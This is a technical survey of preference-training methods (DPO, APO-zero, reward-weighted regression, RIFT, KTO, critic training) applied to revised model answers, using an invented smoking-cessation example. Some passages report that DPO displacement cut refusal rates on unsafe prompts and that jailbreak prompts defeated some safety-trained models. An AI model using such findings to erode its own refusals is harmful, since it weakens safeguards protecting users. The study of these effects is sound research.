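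In a toy version, each word has two coordinates, one for negation and one for how everyday the word is. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, −1) and "Yes" (−2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 2), which points away from negation because "Never" has more of it. Moving in that direction changes the scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" in the proportions 4, 0 and −5. The score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", which lowers the loss, but the score of "Yes" rises most. With starting probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", the probability of "No" would fall.

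For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the network's vectors. Let H_w be the sum of these vectors over the chosen answer and H_l the sum over the rejected one. Then

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w.

This has the same form as the condition in the worked step, where the chosen answer's probability fell because the overlap between the gradients exceeded the squared length of its own gradient. The researchers trained three models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, taken from two ordinary preference datasets. The chosen answers became more probable when scores were low and less probable when scores were high, with larger drops at higher scores.

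An earlier paper had blamed displacement on pairs that differ by only a few edits, but Razin and colleagues found almost no relation between edit distance and the fall in the chosen answer's probability. A revision is therefore not risky merely because it copies most of its original. If the shared opening contributes P to both answers' vector sums, and the changed passages contribute C in the chosen answer and R in the rejected one, the score becomes (P + C) · (R − C). The network's vectors mostly point in similar directions, so a longer rejected passage tends to raise the score. By this measure, a revision that only cuts the lecture is riskier to train on than one that replaces it with a longer plan. However, Razin and colleagues tested the score on sampled answers, not on revisions.

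Displacement can undo safety training. In another experiment, the researchers sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt and preferred refusal to compliance. The models already refused often, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, and the researchers used a reward model to choose between them. On the training prompts, DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, although refusal was the only goal. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Pairs of two refusals tended to have high scores, as did pairs in which both answers complied. The closest equivalents among revision pairs are those in which the accepted and rejected revisions are both good or both bad, which made up about a third of the revision pairs in the running example.

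Displacement matters more when few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this as an explanation for earlier findings that DPO tends to harm mathematical reasoning, where almost any text that gains probability is wrong. Good advice on quitting smoking can take many forms, so displaced probability may go to another decent plan, but it may also go to the evasive reply.

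A related problem occurs in reinforcement learning, where penalising wrong solutions can suppress the steps they share with right ones. *ResRL* reduces the penalty on the parts of a wrong solution that resemble right ones in the network's internal representations. On mathematics, its accuracy averaged over 16 attempts was 9.4% higher than that of an earlier method that only strengthened the penalty.

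### Keeping the chosen answer likely

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, traced the problem to the rejected answer's influence on the loss. In their illustration, the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. If training lowers these to 0.2 and 0.001, the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 0.69 and the rejected one's by 4.61, giving a margin of 3.91. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52, while the total probability of all other texts rises from 0.5 to about 0.8.

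The DPO loss approaches its minimum as the rejected answer's probability falls to zero, as long as the chosen answer keeps some probability. *RIFT* describes the same runaway effect when training gives rejected texts a negative weight. DPO scales each update by a factor that shrinks as the gap between the two answers grows, which slows the effect but doesn't set a floor on the rejected answer's probability.

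*DPO-Positive* adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

L = −log σ(β[Δ − λ max(0, log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π(y_w | x))]).

In *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) describe adopting this loss for a Polish language model after experimenting with several alternatives. They set λ to 2.5 and trained on 72,000 pairs, mainly to teach a preferred style. They wanted to guard against displacement in pairs that differ by only a few edits, though Razin and colleagues' results call into question whether such pairs are especially prone to it.

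The penalty discourages displacement but doesn't rule it out, because a large enough fall in the rejected answer's probability can always offset a moderate fall in the chosen one's. With λ = 2.5, halving the chosen answer's probability in Cho and colleagues' illustration adds a penalty of 1.73. That leaves 2.18 of the 3.91 margin and gives a loss of 0.59, still lower than at the start.

Cho and colleagues' own remedy limits how much training can lower the loss by making the rejected answer less likely. They replace the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities. With equal parts of each, a fall from 0.1 to 0.001 counts only as a fall to 0.0505. This is slightly too little to offset a halving of the chosen answer's probability, so the two changes together no longer improve the loss. For a single pair, they prove that the chosen answer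 then keeps at least half its original probability, as long as the loss falls at every step.

A common alternative is to add an ordinary fine-tuning term on the chosen answer to the DPO loss. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, this also prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering the pairs raised refusals more. However, the fine-tuning term can dominate training. When β = 0.1, DPO initially pushes the chosen answer up with a weight of 0.05, while a typical fine-tuning weight is 1, twenty times as large. DPO's weight then shrinks as the margin grows, while the fine-tuning weight stays the same.

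Training can still make the rejected answers much less likely while barely changing the probability of the chosen ones. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) combines a length-adjusted form of DPO with a fine-tuning term. Reward here is the change in log-probability from the reference model, scaled by β. In one configuration, the reward of the chosen answers stayed between −0.07 and +0.05, while that of the rejected answers fell to −14.2.

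Some pairs may be better suited to fine-tuning alone. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted a public preference dataset by the difference between the two answers' quality scores and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three bands. Models trained on pairs with smaller differences performed worse. Using DPO on the clear pairs and fine-tuning on only the chosen answers from the 7,387 closest pairs worked better than using DPO on all the pairs. They suggest displacement as the reason, but wrong labels are also more common among close pairs and would produce the same pattern. Applied to revisions, their method would discard the rejected version whenever the two versions are close in quality.

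### Revisions by a stronger model

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues addressed displacement differently, by specifying which way each probability should move. Their August 2024 study used models that are now old, but it compares revision pairs with other pairs more carefully than most later work.

They call their main loss *APO-zero*, after anchored preference optimization. Writing r_w and r_l for the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, again β times the change in log-probability from the reference, it is

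L = −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l).

APO-zero's loss has a separate term for each answer. If training has lowered the rejected answer's reward to −3 and left the chosen answer's at zero, DPO's push on both answers has shrunk to about a tenth of its initial strength, so the chosen answer may never recover. APO-zero's push on the rejected answer has also weakened, but its push on the chosen answer is as strong as at the start.

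A second loss, *APO-down*, lowers the probability of both answers, and lowers that of the rejected one more. It is meant for pairs in which even the chosen answer is worse than what the model normally writes. If a model's answers usually score 9 out of 10 and the two answers in a pair score 8 and 6, making the 8 more likely would lower the model's average score.

This distinction matters for rejected revisions, although D'Oosterlinck and colleagues didn't train on any. When a pair ranks an original above its rejected revision, the chosen text is the moralising lecture. APO-zero would train the model to lecture more, whereas APO-down would make the evasive reply less likely without promoting the lecture. APO-zero is better suited to pairs that rank an accepted revision above a rejected one, because the accepted revision is usually better than the model's ordinary output.

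To build preference pairs with a method they call CLAIR, the researchers sampled answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 32,000 prompts. GPT-4-turbo then revised each answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. The revision was always the chosen text and the original always the rejected one, with no filtering. In a control called Stronger Preferred, the chosen text was a new answer that GPT-4-turbo wrote to each prompt instead of a revision.

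Training ran for 18 rounds, and a checkpoint was saved after each and tested on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Before this training, the model scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version. The table gives the change from that score, in percentage points, for the best checkpoint and for the average of all 18. KTO-pair is a related loss that compares each answer's reward with the model's overall drift from the reference model.

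| Training method | CLAIR, June: best | CLAIR, June: mean | CLAIR, August: best | CLAIR, August: mean | Stronger Preferred, June: best | Stronger Preferred, June: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chosen text | 0.65 | −0.91 | 2.70 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 0.49 |
| DPO | 0.55 | −1.68 | 5.05 | 2.77 | −5.00 | −6.94 |
| KTO-pair | 2.15 | 0.79 | 4.65 | 2.92 | −1.20 | −5.21 |
| APO-zero | 7.65 | 2.93 | 5.95 | 4.39 | −1.70 | −2.72 |
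| APO-down | −1.05 | −5.22 | −1.20 | −3.61 | −6.50 | −12.51 |

On the June questions, using the originals as negatives in DPO did no better than fine-tuning on the revisions alone. With APO-zero, the same pairs produced the largest gain in the study, 7.65 points, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. The negatives were therefore useful, but only with a loss that also raised the probability of the revisions.

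The control suggests that CLAIR's gains come partly from the close match between the two texts in each pair. GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen texts in both datasets, and fine-tuning on its fresh answers worked better than fine-tuning on its revisions. But when trained on the fresh-answer pairs, every loss that used the rejected answers did worse than fine-tuning on both versions of the test. A fresh answer differs from the rejected one in many ways unrelated to quality, and the contrastive losses also trained the model on those differences.

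The headline figure of 7.65 comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, which was selected using the same questions that produced the figure. The average gain of 2.93 is a fairer estimate. DPO also does much better on the August questions, with a mean gain of 2.77 against 0.92 for fine-tuning, so its failure on the June questions may partly reflect the choice of questions. The June figures for fine-tuning are also doubtful. The paper's table gives the same numbers, including the standard deviation, for fine-tuning on CLAIR revisions and for fine-tuning on the better of two sampled answers, which looks like a copying error.

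Revision pairs didn't give the best result in every comparison. On AlpacaEval 2, which relies on a judge model, pairs of the model's own sampled answers gave the largest gain, 7.63 points with APO-down, compared with 5.08 for CLAIR's revision pairs with APO-zero. The reviser was also much stronger than the model in training, so its revisions could contain knowledge that a model revising its own answers would lack.

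### Models that revise their own answers

Later work does without a stronger reviser. *ARIES* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), also known as EVOLVE, trained Llama-3.1-8B to improve its own answers and then used the improved versions as training data. Prompting alone wasn't enough, because models trained with ordinary DPO often gave worse answers when asked to refine their work.

Training combines the usual DPO loss with a second loss for refinement. The second loss trains the model to prefer writing the better answer when given a prompt and a poor answer, and to prefer keeping the better answer when given that one. It targets a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, which removes one reason for training to keep lowering the probability of rejected texts.

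The trained model then answered 5,000 new prompts and refined each answer three times. In one version of the experiment, the researchers marked every first answer as rejected and every third refinement as chosen, with no filter. In the other, a reward model scored all four answers, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. They then ran a second round with 10,000 more prompts.

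On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for answer length, the model started at 19.1% when answering directly. After two rounds it reached 28.4% without the filter and 45.0% with it. The unfiltered version beat a method in which the model judged its own samples (18.2%), but fell short of ordinary DPO with the same reward model and independently sampled answers instead of refinements (34.1%). So choosing the right pairs mattered at least as much as having refinements.

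The filtered version can use rejected revisions as negatives, since the lowest-scoring of the four answers may be a refinement that went wrong. The results don't separate those pairs from the ones in which the original scored lowest, or include fine-tuning on the best refinements alone. The 45.0% therefore shows that the whole method works, but not how much the negatives contributed.

The gains extended to mathematics, but again depended largely on the filter. On the competition problems in MATH, direct accuracy rose from 38.3% to 39.5% without the reward model and to 48.7% with it. Zeng and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to noise in the unfiltered pairs, some of which ranked a worse answer above a better one. In the second unfiltered round, the model also gained less from refining its answers than it had in the first.

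### Constitutional recipes with the original as the negative

Evidence on revisions made under written principles is thinner. The best-known open recipe is Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024). Mistral-7B-Instruct answered about 42,600 prompts meant to draw out harmful replies, then criticised and revised its answers using Anthropic's example principles. Hugging Face used half the data for fine-tuning on the revisions and the other half for DPO pairs, with the revision chosen and the original rejected, which Bai and colleagues had not done.

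The DPO stage made no measurable difference to safety. The model trained only on revisions and the model also trained with DPO both avoided harmful content on all ten test prompts. With a jailbreak added to the prompts, both avoided it on five. A baseline trained without the constitutional data avoided harmful content on five of the original prompts and one of the jailbreak prompts. Ten prompts are too few to detect a modest benefit, and the first test left no room for DPO to improve on the revision-only model.

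The recipe's pairs could also teach a model differences that have nothing to do with quality. Some revisions began with a phrase such as "sure, here is a revised response". Original answers would not normally contain this phrase, so DPO would reinforce it as if it made an answer better. The team added worked examples to the revision prompt to discourage such phrases. *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face* (2025), a personal blog, reuses the published pairs for DPO.

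*From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of pairing to supportive conversations. The model first replied to a distressed user. It then followed principles written by the researchers to summarise the user's personality, situation and emotions and rewrite its reply to suit them. After filtering for quality, the researchers used the rewritten reply as the chosen text and the first reply as the rejected one. They ran this loop twice with each of three models.

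Fifty students who talked to successive versions of the Llama-based model rated the later ones higher, especially for engagement, helpfulness and informativeness. On automatic measures, the replies became more varied and shared more short phrases with human-written replies, but ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with the human replies, fell from 16.72 to 15.50.

It is hard to tell how much the rejected replies contributed. Ye and colleagues set DPO's β to 0.1 and added fine-tuning on the chosen replies with a weight of 1. Cho and colleagues calculate that, with these settings, fine-tuning pushes the chosen reply's probability up at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. The comparison models trained on existing conversations, and none trained on the rewritten replies alone, so fine-tuning on good revisions might account for most of the improvement.

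Other methods leave the original response out of the preference pairs. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on 10,000 of its own revisions, then sampled two new answers to each prompt and had GPT-4o pick the less harmful one for DPO. The attack success rate fell from 71% to 42%, but the average helpfulness score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, and the final model sometimes repeated polite closing sentences over and over. Zhang traced the repetition to revisions that ended in strings of repeated emojis and had not been filtered out before fine-tuning.

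Pairing those revisions with their originals, with the revisions as the chosen texts, could have made the problem worse, because the emojis would have been one of the clearest differences between chosen and rejected texts. A simple rule could instead have identified the emoji-filled revisions so that they could be ranked below their originals. These negatives would have had reliable labels, since recognising a string of repeated emojis takes far less judgment than deciding whether a reply is tactful or evasive.

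## Weighting revisions by their scores

A preference pair records which of two texts the judge preferred, but not by how much. Reward-weighted regression keeps the scores. The developer fine-tunes on every revision, accepted or rejected, and counts each one in proportion to a weight that grows with its score:

L = −Σ exp(rᵢ/τ) log π(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Here rᵢ is the score of revision yᵢ, and the temperature τ sets how steeply the weight rises with the score. This basic form needs neither pairs nor a reference model.

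### What the temperature does

Suppose a judge scores three revisions of the answer to the smoker on a scale from 0 to 1. The full quitting plan gets 0.9, a shorter plan without the telephone quitline gets 0.6, and the evasive reply gets 0.2. At τ = 0.2, their weights are exp(4.5), exp(3) and exp(1), or about 90, 20 and 2.7. At τ = 1, the weights are about 2.5, 1.8 and 1.2. The table shows each revision's share of the total weight, and its share under hard filtering with a pass mark of 0.6.

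| Revision | Score | Hard filtering | τ = 0.2 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 0.9 | 50% | 80% | 45% |
| Shorter plan | 0.6 | 50% | 18% | 33% |
| Evasive reply | 0.2 | 0% | 2% | 22% |

Hard filtering is the same loss with a weight of 1 for each accepted revision and 0 for each rejected one. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes it as reward-weighted fine-tuning in which every answer with a negative reward gets zero weight. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also uses reward-weighted regression to connect supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

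A very low temperature has almost the same effect as a filter that keeps only the best revision of each original. At τ = 0.05, the full plan has 99.8% of the weight. At a very high temperature, all three weights are nearly equal, as if there were no filter.

The weights carry more information than a pass/fail label only when the scores are graded. If the judge gives only 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a pass counts 148 times as much as a fail at τ = 0.2 and 2.7 times as much at τ = 1, but all failed revisions get the same weight, however close they came to passing.

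### Low scores still count in favour

An exponential is always positive, so even the evasive reply has a positive weight. Its own term in the loss raises its probability, though only weakly. The reply becomes less likely only if the better revisions gain enough probability to take some away from it.

Suppose the model can write only these three revisions, with probabilities of 20% for the full plan, 30% for the shorter plan and 50% for the evasive reply. If the developer samples many revisions and trains until the loss stops falling, each revision's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times its weight. The evasive reply then falls from 50% to only 37% at τ = 1, but to 5% at τ = 0.2 and to zero with hard filtering.

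Hard filtering discards rejected revisions, while reward weighting can keep them as weak positive examples, not as negative ones. This helps when the judge underrates a good revision, because the revision still influences training. The drawback is clearest when a prompt's only revision is bad. The loss for that prompt is lowest when the model always writes the bad revision, however small its weight. The small weight only makes the model learn it more slowly.

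### From robot arms to language models

The method comes from robotics. *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) uses it to learn motor commands that move a robot arm's hand along a path with little effort. The arm tries commands, and a regression fits the controller to them, giving more weight to those that worked well. The derivation treats rewards as probabilities, so it must first make every reward non-negative.

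Their formula for the weight was τ exp(−τr), which falls as r rises, so a lower r is better. The algorithm also adjusted τ as it learned, which made learning about four times as fast in a simple one-dimensional test. Later work uses the form exp(r/τ). For example, Peng, Kumar and colleagues used it in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) to train simulated characters to move.

For language models, the same weights follow from the ideal model that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO, with τ in place of β. Fine-tuning on answers sampled from the ideal model would train a model towards it, but nobody can sample from it directly. In *RLHF in an SFT Way*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) instead sample from the reference model and weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the ideal model to its probability under the reference model. An answer that the ideal model would write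 twice as often as the reference model gets a weight of two. The ratio equals exp(r/τ)/Z(x), which is the reward weight with an extra scaling factor for each prompt.

Du and colleagues report results 7.16% better than DPO's on average for helpfulness and harmlessness. These goals are closer to the aims of written principles than mathematics is, but the training texts were ordinary answers, not revisions. The method also depended on good scores. On the first dataset tried, the reward models sometimes scored the answer people had rejected above the one people had chosen. This hurt the method so much that Du and colleagues switched to a different dataset.

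### Centring the scores on each prompt

Weighting revisions by their raw scores favours easy prompts. Suppose three revisions for an easy prompt score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and three for a hard prompt score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At τ = 0.2, the easy prompt's revisions have about 20 times as much total weight as the hard prompt's. Training then concentrates on a prompt that the model already handles well, and the best revision for the hard prompt has less weight than the worst revision for the easy one.

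Peng and colleagues subtract a baseline from each reward before taking the exponential. The baseline is the reward the learner normally expects in that situation, and the difference is called the advantage. Here the baseline can be the average score for the prompt. Subtracting it turns both sets of scores into 0.1, 0 and −0.1, so the two prompts have equal total weight. The relative weights within each prompt stay the same, because subtracting a constant from every score divides every weight by the same number.

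A negative advantage still gives a positive weight. At τ = 0.2, an advantage of −0.1 gives a weight of exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. Peng and colleagues cap the weights, since a few very large ones can destabilise training.

### RISE and repeated attempts

In *Recursive Introspection*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied these weights to a model's attempts to correct itself. Their method, RISE, is the closest historical case to weighting revisions, although its tasks are mathematics problems and its models are now old. The model attempts a problem, then receives a fixed message that its answer is wrong and it should try again, with no critique explaining the error.

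To build the training data, the researchers ran the current model for one or more attempts and then added a better answer. In the main version, this was the best of five responses from a stronger model such as GPT-3.5. In the self-generated version, it was the best of 16 samples from the model itself. Training maximises

Σₜ exp(rₜ/τ) log π(yₜ | sₜ),

where yₜ is the answer at attempt t, and rₜ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The context sₜ contains the problem, all earlier attempts and the messages between them. A failed attempt can therefore serve as a low-weight target and also as part of the context for the next answer. In the second role it isn't an example to imitate at all, because the model learns what to write after seeing it.

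In early tests, the weighting favoured problems that the model already solved, so Qu and colleagues centred the rewards on the average over all attempts at the same problem. Their description of this step is ambiguous. They say they "center the exponentiated rewards around the mean", which would literally give below-average attempts negative weights. But they compare the step to advantage-weighted regression, which subtracts the mean before taking the exponential and so keeps every weight positive.

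The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on the harder MATH problems after the last round of training. The third column shows accuracy with a majority vote over five successive attempts, and the fourth with a majority vote over five independent first attempts, which use about as many samples. During the successive attempts, the model was always told its answer was wrong, even when it was right.

| Model, test and source of better answers | First attempt | Five successive | Five independent |
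|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K, stronger model | 37.3% | 55.0% | 51.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, MATH, stronger model | 5.8% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K, stronger model | 35.3% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| Mistral 7B, MATH, stronger model | 6.7% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K, own samples | 65.6% | 73.8% | 80.7% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K, own samples | 36.8% | 39.5% | 44.4% |

When a stronger model helped, successive attempts beat independent ones in three of four cases and tied in the fourth. Independent attempts did better without that help. The self-generated version ran for only one round. For Mistral, it barely improved on the untrained model, which already reached 39.0% with five successive attempts. The paper reports that Mistral gained 6.6 points over its first attempt, but the scores it lists, 36.8% and 39.5%, differ by 2.7 points.

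The researchers also varied the training data and found that weighted training on all attempts worked better than training only on the successful ones. This is direct evidence against hard filtering, but filtering also left less data, so the advantage may come partly from the larger training set. Showing the failed attempts before the right answer also worked better than showing the right answer straight after the problem. The benefit of keeping failures may therefore come as much from using them as context as from weighting them.

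The researchers also tested adding a turn after a right answer to the training data, which usually contained only corrections of wrong answers. When the added turn repeated the right answer, Llama 2's accuracy after five attempts on GSM8K fell from 50.7% to 46.2%. When it gave a different right answer, accuracy rose slightly, from 50.7% to 51.1%. The researchers suspect that the repeated text taught the model a spurious pattern.

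The results also depended on which model made the mistakes. Mistral reached 62.7% when trained on attempts by the weaker Llama 2, compared with 59.2% when trained on its own attempts. Llama 2 reached 45.2% when trained on Mistral's attempts, compared with 50.7% when trained on its own. A developer could therefore reuse a weaker model's failed revisions to train a stronger one, at least in mathematics, but using a stronger model's failures to train a weaker one looks less promising.

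### What happens when a weight is negative

A rejected revision is a true negative example only if its weight is below zero. The developer can produce negative weights by leaving out the exponential and using each score minus the average as the weight. The three revisions of the smoker's answer have an average score of 0.57, so the weights are 0.33 for the full plan, 0.03 for the shorter plan and −0.37 for the evasive reply.

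With an ordinary log-probability loss, negative weights cause runaway suppression of rejected texts. The loss for an answer with probability p and weight r is −r log p. This can't fall below zero when r is positive, but when r is −0.2 the loss is 0.2 log p, which falls without limit as p approaches zero.

The derivative of the loss with respect to p is −r/p, which grows without limit as p shrinks. Liu and colleagues call this an exploding gradient, but the effect on the model's parameters is smaller. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so p cancels, leaving −r∇log p. This gradient doesn't fade as the answer becomes less likely, so training keeps suppressing an answer that the model would almost never write.

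The problem arises with stored answers. When a model learns from fresh samples, it seldom produces an answer that has become improbable, so training gradually stops lowering that answer's probability. Le Roux and colleagues point out that this does not happen with a stored dataset, because the same bad answer appears in every pass through the data. Rejected revisions on a developer's disk are such a dataset.

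### RIFT's linear penalty

RIFT, the method that Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, keeps the logarithm for positive rewards and replaces it with the plain probability for negative ones:

- for r > 0, the loss is −r log p;
- for r < 0, the loss is −r p.

Right answers get a reward of +1 and wrong ones a reward of −0.2. The substitute loss for a wrong answer always lies between 0 and 0.2, and the training signal against that answer weakens as p falls. This loss comes from the approximation log p ≈ p − 1, which is accurate only when p is near 1. At p = 0.01, the logarithm is −4.6 and the approximation is −0.99. Liu and colleagues accept the inaccuracy for the sake of stability.

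The penalty's effect depends on whether p is the probability of a whole answer or of a single token. The main formula uses the whole answer, while an appendix discusses the penalty token by token. A whole answer with a log-probability of −50, like the smoker's original, has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²². The push against it is proportional to p, so it would be too small to have any effect, and RIFT would in practice be hard filtering. Applied to each token, the penalty does have an effect, but it pushes hardest against the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability. Many of these will be ordinary words and correct steps that good answers also contain.

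Le Roux and colleagues avoid this problem by instead multiplying the negative weight on a bad answer by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled, capped at 1. The ratio starts at 1 for an answer of any length. If the answer's log-probability then falls from −50 to −53, the negative weight shrinks to 5% of its initial size. In their GSM8K experiments with Llama 3 8B, negative weights without this ratio badly damaged accuracy as the model moved away from the stored data. DPO did better, but its final accuracy was well below that of the method with the ratio.

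### RIFT against hard filtering

In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained three models with RIFT. Each model generated eight solutions per problem for 3,000 MATH problems or 4,000 NuminaMath problems. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

| Model and training problems | Untrained | Hard filtering | DPO | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 22.5% | 25.6% | 31.0% | 37.0% |
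| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 29.0% | 45.8% | 40.7% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 29.5% | 42.4% | 41.6% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 22.5% | 35.9% | 35.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 29.0% | 45.4% | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, NuminaMath | 29.5% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 42.9% |

RIFT had the best average in every row. Its lead over hard filtering was 11.4 points in the first row and between 1.8 and 3.9 points in the others. The large lead seems to reflect an unusually poor result for hard filtering, since the same model did about ten points better with hard filtering on NuminaMath, even though that training set contained fewer correct solutions (11,235 against 15,941).

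The learning rate may explain part of the difference. Hard filtering used a rate of 10⁻⁵ and RIFT used 2 × 10⁻⁶, so each hard-filtering step was five times as large for the same gradient. Training a model on its own solutions with large steps could harm it whether or not the wrong solutions are discarded. The fairest control would be RIFT with the negative reward set to zero, which is hard filtering at RIFT's learning rate, but the paper doesn't include it.

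The closest test varied the negative reward on the smallest model. Rewards of −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8 gave averages of 37.5%, 36.8% and 37.2%, differences no larger than the usual variation between runs on a single test. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness. But if a fourfold change in the penalty makes almost no difference, the penalty itself may have very little effect, as it would if p were the probability of a whole answer.

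There is some evidence that the wrong answers helped. RIFT's lead tended to be larger when more of the problems had both right and wrong solutions among the eight samples. On MATH, the share of such problems fell from 84.7% to 64.9% to 32.4% across the three models, and the lead fell from 11.4 to 2.9 to 1.9 points. On NuminaMath, both the share and the lead rose across the same models. However, three models per dataset is a small sample, and the 11.4-point lead depends on the doubtful baseline.

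DPO was also at a disadvantage because of how its pairs were built. Each pair compared one of the model's solutions with the dataset's reference solution, instead of comparing a right solution from the model with a wrong one. The model's solution was the chosen text whenever it was right, so about two thirds of the pairs for the smallest model on MATH had a correct reference solution as the rejected text. RIFT's lead over DPO is therefore weak evidence of how the two would compare if DPO had well-built pairs.

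The largest lead the paper reports for RIFT is unreliable. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on MATH is said to beat hard filtering by 19.1 points on the share of problems with at least one correct solution in eight attempts. But all seven hard-filtering scores in that row of the table are identical to scores printed elsewhere for Qwen3-1.7B on a different measure, average accuracy. This looks like a copying error, so the true lead is unknown.

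Liu and colleagues also tried RIFT on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers to general instructions with quality ratings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 33.2% on three general tests, compared with 31.4% after DPO and 28.0% without training. This part of the study, the only one without checkable answers, didn't compare RIFT with hard filtering, and none of the texts were revisions. RIFT used about half as much memory as DPO because it doesn't load a reference model.

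### KTO for answers without a partner

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a relative of DPO that doesn't need pairs. It takes single answers with a label of desirable or undesirable. Let h be the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, and let z be an estimate of how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference model. Apart from constants and optional weights for the two labels, the loss is

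- −σ(β(h − z)) for a desirable answer;
- −σ(β(z − h)) for an undesirable one.

Training therefore raises the probability of desirable answers and lowers that of undesirable ones, relative to the model's overall drift. Because σ always lies between 0 and 1, the loss is bounded below, and the gradient from an undesirable answer shrinks once its probability has fallen far enough. This lets KTO use true negatives without the unbounded loss of a negatively weighted logarithm, which keeps decreasing as the answer's probability approaches zero.

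This method suits a prompt whose only revision failed, because the developer doesn't need to find a better text to pair with that revision. But a revision labeled as bad has to be worse than what the model usually writes, not just below the pass mark.

In Liu and colleagues' comparison on the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on MATH, KTO averaged 35.8%, DPO 31.0% and RIFT 37.0%. KTO's lead over DPO may come partly from DPO's unusual pairs. KTO's peak memory use was 42.9 gigabytes, about the same as DPO's and twice RIFT's, because KTO, like DPO, needs the reference model.

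## Training critics and checkers on rejected revisions

The methods described so far use rejected revisions to change how a model writes. Developers can instead use them to train a *critic*, a model that writes critiques, or a *checker*, a model that scores finished answers. Either can be separate from the *writer*, the model that answers and revises, so the writer never has to train on the rejected text. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. A few experiments use open-ended writing, which is closer to the task of judging revisions against written principles.

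### One record of contrastive critique data

*Contrastive critique data* pairs a critique that led to an accepted revision with a critique of the same original that led to a rejected one. Here is an invented record for the smoker's prompt, with shortened texts.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | I've started smoking again after two years. I want to stop before my wedding in June. |
| Principle | Help people with their own decisions without moralising. |
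| Original | Every cigarette damages your lungs. After two years without one, think how let down your family must feel. Nicotine patches may help. |
| Chosen critique | The user has already decided to quit, so the lecture is no use to them. Replace it with a plan: a date, something for cravings and a number to call. |
| Its revision (accepted) | Set a quit date three weeks before the wedding. Wear a patch each day, keep gum for sudden cravings, and call a quitline if you slip. |
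| Rejected critique | The answer moralises. Remove everything that judges the user or tells them what to do. |
| Its revision (rejected) | Everyone's circumstances are different. A doctor can advise you. |

The critic reads the prompt, the principle and the original. DPO then raises the probability of the chosen critique relative to the rejected one. The critic doesn't learn to write either revision, because the revisions only determine which critique counts as chosen. In this record, the rejected critique correctly identifies the lecture but doesn't say what should replace it. From many such records, a critic could learn that a useful critique also says what to add.

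### What caused the rejection

Training on this record assumes that the critique caused the verdict, but the writer may have carried out a good critique badly, or the filter may have made a mistake. In the first smoking example, the quitting plan and the evasive reply came from the same critique, so the rejection of the evasive reply was not evidence against that critique. Acceptances are ambiguous too, because a capable writer may improve an answer regardless of the critique.

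In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the improvement from revision comes from the critique. An 8-billion-parameter model revised its answers to WritingBench, a set of writing tasks on which the original answers scored 72.33. Revising with a critique of the answer raised the score by 2.78 points. Revising without a critique raised it by 0.97 points, about a third as much, and revising with a critique of a different answer raised it by 0.55.

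They also varied the size of each model. A judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but those critiques led to revisions that were hardly any better on average. Given the same critiques, larger writers followed them more closely than smaller ones did and improved their answers more.

Suppose a good critique leads to a good revision 80% of the time and a poor critique does so 40% of the time. The filter from the running example, which accepts 80% of good revisions and 20% of bad ones, then accepts 68% of the revisions from the good critique and 44% of those from the poor one. If the developer draws one revision from each and keeps the cases where only one passes, 27% of the records will wrongly mark the poor critique as chosen.

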